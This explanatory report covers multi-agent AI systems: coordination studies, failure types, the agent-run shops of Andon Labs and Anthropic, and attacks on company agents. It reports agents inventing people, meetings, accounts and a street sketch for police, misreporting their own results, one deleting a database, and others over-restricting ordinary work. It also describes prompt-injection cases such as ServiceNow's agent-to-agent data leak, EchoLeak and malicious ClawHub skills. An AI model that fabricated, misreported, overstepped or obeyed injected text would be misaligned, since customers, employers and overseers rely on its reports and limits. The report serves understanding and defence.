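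A $42 refund that takes three steps is more like the wall than the merger. But Kim and colleagues did not test a shop that runs a thousand copies of its refund agent, each on a different email. The agents in their independent groups all worked on the same question, so the poor results of those groups are not evidence against simple copies with separate jobs.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. They call this ceiling their most robust result, but the support for it is weaker than that. The term that directly measures whether extra agents help less on easy tasks was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test that accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. A single agent's score still predicted how well an arrangement did under that test, but this could simply mean that easy tasks are easy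 for groups too. On the office work, decentralised groups beat a single agent that already scored 63%. Later tests on web research do fit the ceiling, as the best group raised GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48% but raised Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%.

The paper's "trace-level" measure of errors is an estimate, from the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. By this measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups, 7.8 in decentralised ones, 5.1 in hybrids and 4.4 under an orchestrator. The share of tasks that failed grew much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks overall, compared with 53% for one agent. It makes sense that centralised groups did better on the trace-level measure, because an orchestrator that compares results can reject a wrong one. However, the measure did not significantly predict success once the researchers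 accounted for the other differences between arrangements.

Coordination also took time. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralised group 28 and a hybrid group 44. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula *T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, where *T* is the number of turns and *n* the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. The largest group in the experiments had nine, so the formula is a poor guide to the fleets of hundreds of subagents that Anthropic described in 2026. Those fleets also use much stronger models, and their operators can tune the instructions for each role, which the team deliberately did not do.

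### Paying for more work

An operator may be willing to spend more on a group of agents if it gives better answers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is an early account of a product that makes this tradeoff. A lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and combines their findings. On Anthropic's own research test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the group split up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

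The group also used far more computing power. Providers measure and bill text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In data from Anthropic, which earns money from token use, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group used about fifteen times as many. On a separate public test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than the division of labour. Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

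Early versions of the system wasted much of this effort. The lead agent started 50 subagents for simple questions, and some agents kept searching for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave only the instruction to "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, suitable tools and clear boundaries. It also added rules for how much effort to use: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

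Anthropic thought that most coding offered less parallel work than research. Stripe and OpenAI mostly give each agent in their coding fleets a separate ticket instead of having several agents write one change, which is consistent with this view.

Newer measurements still show total token use rising with group size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) counted the tokens that groups of different sizes used to build web applications. Use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as the groups grew, so eight agents are not the cheapest choice. For example, if four agents used 60,000 tokens each and eight used 50,000 each, the total would still rise from 240,000 to 400,000. The operator has to decide whether a faster or better result is worth the extra tokens.

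### What goes wrong inside a group

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of failure in logs from seven open-source systems, several of which imitate a software team with roles such as planner and tester. Annotators read more than 150 of the logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a fixed list of failures, wrote down each problem, and sorted their notes into types.

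Three annotators then labelled the same five logs separately and scored 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. They rewrote the definitions and scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five logs. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the remaining logs, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

The result was a list of 14 types of failure in three classes. In the final version, which covers 1,642 logs, 44.2% of failures came from system design, 32.3% from misalignment between agents and 23.5% from poor checking. The order was the same in an earlier version with about 200 logs, where the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

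Design failures include repeating finished steps, ignoring the task's requirements and not recognising when the job is done. In one case of misalignment, a supervisor told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent read instructions stating that the username was a phone number, but it didn't pass this on and the supervisor never asked, so the login kept failing. Poor checking let through a chess program that accepted illegal moves, because the reviewing agent checked things like whether the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess.

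Better organisation helped even when the model stayed the same. Adding a check against the task's overall aims raised the success rate of ChatDev, one of the software-team systems, by 15.6 percentage points, though many of its programs still failed. The shares for each failure type count labelled failures, not failed tasks. Some of the most common types, such as repeating a step, also affect an agent working alone, so the list does not isolate the harm caused by working in a group.

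The original systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, but work from 2026 finds that poor checking persists in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to newer models and found that incorrect checks strongly predicted failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, these checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Misalignment also persists. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting group in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority abandoned its view.

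Other failures become worse when agents work for different people and hold private information, as a shop's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes distorting the scope of a delegated task as a worse form of ignoring the task's requirements. It also adds new failures to the original list, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

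The largest recent study concerns debates between agents. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. They compared 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended in a wrong answer with 500 successful debates. Errors in reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents then stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones, and agreed too early in 71%, compared with 20%.

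Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Groups built from one model also recovered from errors less often than mixed groups, possibly because their members had the same blind spots. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and open-weight, so today's strongest models may recover more often. Even so, operators should probably check that their existing agents can see the right records before adding more.

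### When the software around the agents fails

Agents also fail when the computers they run on restart. Many operators package an agent in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes routinely stop and replace containers, for example during an update, and anything stored only inside a container is lost. This can happen while an agent is halfway through a conversation or waiting for a person to approve a refund.

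Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, studied this conflict in agents built with LangGraph, a popular open-source framework. They derived 14 guarantees that a working deployment may need by comparing the framework's documentation with that of the container platforms. Then they inspected the code of 433 public agent systems to see which guarantees applied to each system and whether it met them.

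Of the 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose it in a restart and 110 (41.5%) would lose it when the platform replaced the container. Of the 56 systems that paused for human input, 23 would lose the paused job in a restart. In a shop, for example, a refund awaiting approval would disappear, and neither the employee nor the customer would be told. Even if the information is saved, the system needs a way to resume the interrupted job, and 54 of the 61 systems that ran agents in the background had none.

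To check these predictions, the researchers ran 12 of the systems and caused restarts, crashes and other routine events. Of 16 predicted failures, 14 happened. In the other two cases, both in one system, the downloaded software contained safeguards that the public code did not show. All seven predictions of safe behaviour that the researchers could score were correct.

When an interrupted job resumed, the agent ran the interrupted step again, so it could resend an email or repeat a payment unless the service recognised the repeat, for example through a payment key. The researchers also found 122 repairs in the histories of public projects, but only two-thirds fully solved the problem. Of 13 repairs meant to let agents finish their work before a shutdown, 11 kept the platform's default limit of ten seconds.

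These were public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), and each ran one agent system. Companies with their own operations staff may do better. But a fleet that shares one database or cluster of machines can lose many agents' work in a single restart.

Agents can also have outdated or incomplete information. Of 19 systems that ran several copies of an agent and needed saved information, three did not give every copy access to the same records, so a customer's second message could reach a copy that had no record of the first. In contrast, 6% of all the systems put every user into one conversation. Even correctly shared information goes out of date, so if the purchasing agent recorded a kettle price in March, it should check the price again before ordering in June. Storing the date and source with each fact lets the harness enforce this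 check.

Agents that never communicate can still cause each other's requests to fail when they share a rate limit. A model provider or other service may limit requests per minute, often across a business's whole account. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and each agent sends 30 requests a minute. Thirty agents stay under the limit, but forty send 1,200 requests, and the service rejects 200. If the rejected agents all retry immediately, they compete with new work and even more requests fail. Agents should wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that they don't all retry together. A better remedy is a single queue for all the agents, which can put a waiting customer ahead of an overnight report. The harness must also report a rejected lookup as a failure. Otherwise, an agent checking for earlier refunds may receive an empty reply and conclude that the customer has had none.

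Endless replanning is harder to notice, because the agents look busy. For example, a planner asks a worker for stock figures, the worker's tool fails, and the planner writes a new plan that needs the same tool. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in live systems that includes runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. A cap on steps, time and spending limits the waste. The harness can also check for progress outside the conversation, and pass the job to a person if, say, three plans in a row have changed nothing in the shop's records.

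### From a wrong figure to a wrong order

In a cascade, one agent makes an error, and other agents accept it and pass it on. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), this happens when one agent's unchecked output becomes the next agent's input.

Suppose a shop sells about 40 kettles a week and has 60 in stock. A reporting agent opens the warehouse's sales file, which lists 40 kettles, but takes the number to mean cartons of twelve and reports that the shop sold 480 kettles last week. A forecasting agent reads the report, attributes the jump to cold weather, and predicts sales of 480 a week for the next four weeks, or 1,920 in all. A purchasing agent subtracts the 60 in stock and prepares an order for 1,860 kettles at $21 each. A finance agent confirms that the supplier is on the approved list and that the order comes to $39,060, then pays.

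The right order was 100 kettles for $2,100. The shop now has 1,760 kettles too many, enough for 44 weeks.

Only the reporting agent misread anything, and no program crashed or returned an error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal. The forecasting agent supplied a reason for the jump, which gave the purchasing agent less cause to doubt it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a similar case, in which the later stages of a forecasting chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

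The best place for a check is between the reporting agent and the forecasting agent, where ordinary code can compare the summary with the shop's payment records. At $42 each, 40 kettles bring in $1,680, while 480 would have brought in $20,160. This works because the payment records don't depend on the warehouse file or on how an agent read it. A second agent that reviewed only the summary would find nothing wrong, and one that reread the file using the same model might make the same mistake about cartons.

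A later check can still prevent the payment. The shop could require an employee to approve any order that exceeds $5,000 or 320 kettles, which is eight weeks of normal sales. But other agents may already have used the false forecast to change prices or book warehouse space. The employee also needs to see the payment records and the original line from the warehouse file. An employee who saw only the agents' summary would judge the $39,060 order by the same wrong figure of 480.

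## What happened when agents ran whole shops and small firms?

Since 2025, a few operators have let agents make business decisions that go beyond any single task, such as what to sell, whom to hire and which customers to believe. Most of the well-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents in real businesses, and from Anthropic, its partner in the earliest case.

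The agents made three kinds of mistakes. Some were failures of judgement, where the agent had the facts it needed but still chose badly, for example by selling below cost. Some were failures of memory, where the agent had lost a fact or rule it had earlier. Others were cases of manipulation, where someone talked the agent into acting against its instructions. Each kind needs a different remedy, and newer models have not reduced them equally.

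### Project Vend's first shop

By March 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, but Claudius was not told this.

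The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful goods, but it had little commercial sense. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink for free. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became a craze, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying cubes and selling them at a loss.

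Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius announced it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it could not do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes an invented meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Afterwards Claudius went back to normal. Anthropic could not establish what started the episode. Since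 a standing agent acts on its own notes, an invented entry like this one could just as easily have made its behavior worse.

Other offices had similar trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies. They used six models, served more than 500 users and made over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help. During a "Happy Hour", one agent offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 with the new credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When a customer asked whether the offer made financial sense, the agent estimated that it had sold goods costing about $493,000 for $40, then canceled the orders.

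Agents also invented things to satisfy customers. When asked who kept prices fair, one agent named four members of a pricing team that did not exist. People also copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it could not tell the fake profile from the real one. Andon Labs lost nothing, because a person had to approve the final purchase.

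### Adding a manager and a second shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase. The shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering. A person still checked every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

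Anthropic also added two agents. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set sales targets for Claudius and decided on its financial requests. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a refund costs it $10. Cash approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently, refusing more than a hundred and granting about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

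The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and missed many of the same problems. When an employee proposed agreeing in advance on the price of a large onion purchase in January, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging increasingly grand messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

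Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. In phase one, Claudius answered product requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions required it to look up both before answering. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. The lookup gave Claudius information from outside the conversation before it made a quote.

Anthropic thinks Clothius helped partly because its role was clearly separate. It handled merchandise with its own tools while Claudius concentrated on food and drink, so neither had to approve the other's work. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. Some tungsten cubes did too, though making a profit on them became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them itself.

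These are Anthropic's judgements, and the project was not a controlled experiment. The model, tools and instructions all changed during phase two, and staff were also growing tired of asking for discounts. Nobody ran the same shop with the procedures but without the manager, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Staff could still manipulate the agents. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO. The people running the project had to take back control and give the job to Cash. Ordinary software that accepted one vote per account would have prevented the false count without relying on Claudius's judgment.

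### The Wall Street Journal's trial

In November 2025 Anthropic invited the *Wall Street Journal* to test both versions in its newsroom. Reporter Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, covers three weeks of the trial. The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7 without a manager, kept to its rules while only a few people could message it. Then the paper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared a day when everything was free. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices went to zero. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although the paper returned the PlayStation.

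The second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Cash in charge, ended the free offer and for a while refused further price cuts. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet machine produced a forged company document and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, who discussed the news with Claudius and then accepted it, and everything was free again.

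Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window filled up. If so, the collapse was partly a memory failure. But more memory would not have helped the agents recognize that the minutes were false. They also needed a reliable way to check who could give them orders, such as a list that only the operator can change.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

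Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop in April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a republished *New York Times* article, reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave an agent called Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna found contractors, chose the stock and hired staff. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that about a hundred people applied and that Luna interviewed 20 of them by video call. Luna did not volunteer that it was an AI, but said so when one applicant asked why the camera was off.

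People still did much of the work. NBC News (2026) reported that Andon Labs staff had opened Luna's accounts and approved significant purchases. Andon Labs also legally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In April, one employee earned $24 an hour and two earned $22, without health benefits.

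Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff, SFist (2026) reported. Later that month, scheduling errors closed the shop for three days. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale as merchandise. It also kept buying candles. The shop had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices.

By late April the shop had lost $13,000. In September a reporter from the news site SFGate found that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The $40,000 fall includes money spent on fitting out the shop and on stock it may still sell, so it is not a precise measure of trading losses.

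Luna's estimate that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even looks too low. Rent is about $250 a day, and one clerk working eight hours at $22 an hour costs another $176, which leaves about $74 for the goods, the model and everything else.

One clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible about time off. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

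### A dismissal under a forgotten policy

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own staff handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that for months Luna issued milder warnings and arranged extra training.

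Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. The second instruction came close to suggesting dismissal. Luna found the policy and recommended firing the employee. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna advised giving the news in a conversation, so people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs presented this as the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired someone, but acknowledged that Luna had needed a nudge.

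Andon Labs also replayed the situation with other models and said that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. If the replays included the reminder, they tested the decision but not the actual failure, which was that Luna did not look up its own rule for months. An ordinary attendance program could have counted the late arrivals and shown Luna the policy after the third.

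Reports differ on which Claude model Luna was using. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, the model the shop opened with, and The Star names the newer Opus 4.8. The founders had told KTVU (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*) that they would switch to better models as they came out, so both reports may be right for different months.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. But many Swedish companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital ID that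 an agent cannot have. Vedomosti reports that Mona therefore signed a three-year, fixed-price contract with an electricity supplier that didn't require BankID, instead of looking for the cheapest supplier.

Ordering went badly from the start. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

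Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that Mona forgot an order once the record of it had dropped out. That could explain repeated orders for gloves, but not the eggs, since Mona could have asked what equipment the kitchen had before buying them.

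By May the café had taken in just over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In August, *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026) reported that Mona had spent about $38,000 and taken in $9,000 while running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original budget and the revenue total only $30,000, so either Andon Labs put in more money or the later figure includes costs outside the budget.

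Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut its orders too far. The café had been throwing away unsold pastries over the summer, so Mona stopped buying pastries and all other fresh food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) describes a visit in November, when the only food on sale was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping. People came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

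Some waste is a normal cost of selling fresh food. Suppose the café buys ten pastries for $1.50 each and sells seven for $4 each. It throws three away but still makes $13, and some of the seven customers also buy coffee. Ordering no pastries would eliminate the waste but also all of that income. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that running Mona often cost as much as the café took in that day, or more.

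### Which failures newer models reduced

A trial at *Fortune* magazine in June 2026 gives the clearest sign that agents have become better at resisting manipulation. About 25 editors and reporters tested Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter from the hotel that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected it. Seven months earlier, forged board minutes had fooled both Claudius and Cash. However, one fake letter is a weaker attack than the *Journal*'s campaign, in which dozens of journalists pressed the agents for weeks.

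Vendo's record-keeping was worse. With dozens of requests coming in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent handled a single task very well but got overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Vendo's trouble in June and Luna's lost handbook suggest that memory remains a serious weakness even with models from 2026. An operator can reduce this weakness by keeping orders and policies in a database and having the harness present the relevant record at each decision.

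Agents' judgement has improved where the task is narrow and they have the right tools. Claudius went from selling below cost to setting prices that usually kept a margin. Petersson told *Fortune* that after six months the office shop was doing so well it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better. He gave no figures, and he runs the company that built it. He also said that agents did better in simpler businesses than in the shop and café, which were messier because they involved contractors, baristas and city regulators. The café's results support this, as its newer model still ordered badly, but in a different way.

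None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the model. Andon Labs and Anthropic changed the tools and instructions along with the model, and the vending machine, conference and café involved different tasks.

### Running accounts from small firms

Some small firms publish accounts of their agents as they use them. The best known is SaaStr, which runs conferences and publishes advice for people who build and sell business software. It reports having three people and more than 21 agents. It had a public failure in 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database, but it kept adding agents afterwards.

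SaaStr also describes how guardrails, the rules and checks that restrict an agent, broke one of its agents, a problem that the shops hardly mention. An agent that refuses every unusual request is hard to manipulate, but it is little use to a customer with an unusual but honest question. For example, a sales agent told never to discuss prices could not answer what many buyers ask first. So after adding a restriction, an operator should test ordinary requests as well as attacks.

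SaaStr's revenue figures are self-reported, and readers can't tell from them how much the agents contributed. Sales might also rise because of strong demand for AI software, higher conference prices, or the large audience the firm already had. The company also has a commercial interest in the story, since readers who want to copy its methods are potential customers for its events.

*On Running a Real Business* is a diary post that the AI agent Luna wrote 13 days into its job at Andon Market. It lists what Luna controlled, including the bank account, purchasing, stock, hiring, schedules and a phone system. Luna asked the staff or "the Board" to do physical tasks, and it had to request any new tool. Some of its tools had faults, and it could not open accounts on communication sites even with permission.

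The post says Luna is responsible for running the shop day to day and does not mention the purchase approvals that NBC News reported. Luna also told the *New York Times* in late April that the shop's mix of technology and warmth was "resonating", although the shop had lost $13,000 and had just been closed for three days. An agent's diary can show what information it was working from, but bank records and staff are better sources on how the business is doing.

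### Publicity or test?

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the startup behind it. The dismissal brought Andon Labs a week of headlines. In September the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents, and opened a waiting list, so it now has more to sell than it did in April. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, describes the goal as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop".

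The founders reply that they are testing whether AIs can run a shop, without assuming that they should, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). When the shop opened, they said they did not expect it to make much money. Anthropic likewise describes Project Vend as a stress test, and it invited journalists to break the agents. Both companies have published their agents' embarrassing failures, which a simple advertisement would leave out. But funny failures also attract attention, so publicity could still be a motive.

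A test can also burden people who never agreed to take part. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarises Willison's complaint about the café. Mona's application to the police for outdoor seating included an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, and officials had to spend time on the application. The employees at Andon Market at least have contracts with a human employer.

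The SFGate reporter objects that Andon Market was not set up to produce proper results. This is a fair criticism of the shop as a measurement. It has no similar human-run shop for comparison, the model can change partway through, and some visitors come only because an AI is in charge. If it closed, no one would know whether a person could have made money from the same lease. The individual failures are better supported, because journalists, customers and staff saw many of them, and screens in the shop display its sales to the dollar.

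## How can outsiders turn a company's agents against it?

Outsiders can manipulate an agent by chatting with it, as journalists did at length to get free goods out of Claudius. They can also attack an agent without talking to it, by leaving text for it to read, tampering with its tools or memory, or stealing the keys it uses. Criminals have used some of these methods against hundreds of companies, while others are known mainly from researchers' demonstrations.

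### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

In a direct injection, the person using the agent types a message meant to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something a tool fetches, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. Indirect injection is the bigger problem for a business because the attacker needs no account with the company and the employee who started the task may never see the attacker's instructions.

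Older software had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the customer's entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. The harness can mark where the refund policy ends and the customer's email begins, but the marks are part of the same stream of text, and the model uses them only because it was trained to.

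The model also can't ignore every request in what it reads, because its job includes acting on customers' emails. "Please use my new bank account" may be honest in one email and fraudulent in another. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. This makes injection less likely to work but doesn't prevent it entirely.

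*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems that developers cannot fix as they would an ordinary bug. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Filtering out suspicious text can also keep agents from finishing legitimate work. The detector PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with any information the agent needed from it. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), PromptGuard blocked most injections under one attack, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

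EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let outsiders use an indirect injection to extract a company's data without the victim doing anything, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Microsoft patched it in 2025.

One piece of hostile text can reach many of a company's agents. If fifty copies of a purchasing agent read the same supplier's web page, an instruction hidden there has fifty chances to work.

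### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. An agent that reads outsiders' messages and holds a company's credentials can become one.

The clearest case involving a group of agents is that of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their help desks. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and pass work to one another. In November, the security news site The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company AppOmni had turned this feature against its users.

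AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that sorted and summarised support tickets and one that could read and change records. He then created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and hid an instruction in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to process the ticket, the hidden instruction led it to call the records agent. The records agent then copied confidential text from another ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read it.

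Both agents had the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally use the permissions of whoever starts the task. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email data outside the company.

This attack was a researcher's demonstration, and AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such attacks. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation rather than issuing a patch. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined one team and could discover each other, often without administrators realising it.

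The sorting agent could have done little damage alone. In a fleet, an attacker who fools one agent may be able to use every agent it can call on. For example, a shop might deny its refund agent access to the payroll but let it send requests to a staffing agent that has access. Each agent would have only the access its job needs, but a customer who fooled the refund agent with an email could still reach the payroll through the staffing agent.

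### Tools and skills from strangers

Operators often install tools and instructions that other people wrote. These include skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a particular job. A malicious skill is in effect a prompt injection that the operator installs.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a public marketplace, ClawHub, for skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security had checked 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of these, 335 used a fake installation requirement to put a password stealer on Apple computers. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they could not review the large number of new skills in time.

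These were real attacks on a live marketplace, but the figures count skills, not people who lost passwords or money. ClawHub responded with automatic screening. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One contained 22 MB of filler, making it too big for many scanners to examine. Two others led to password stealers for Macs.

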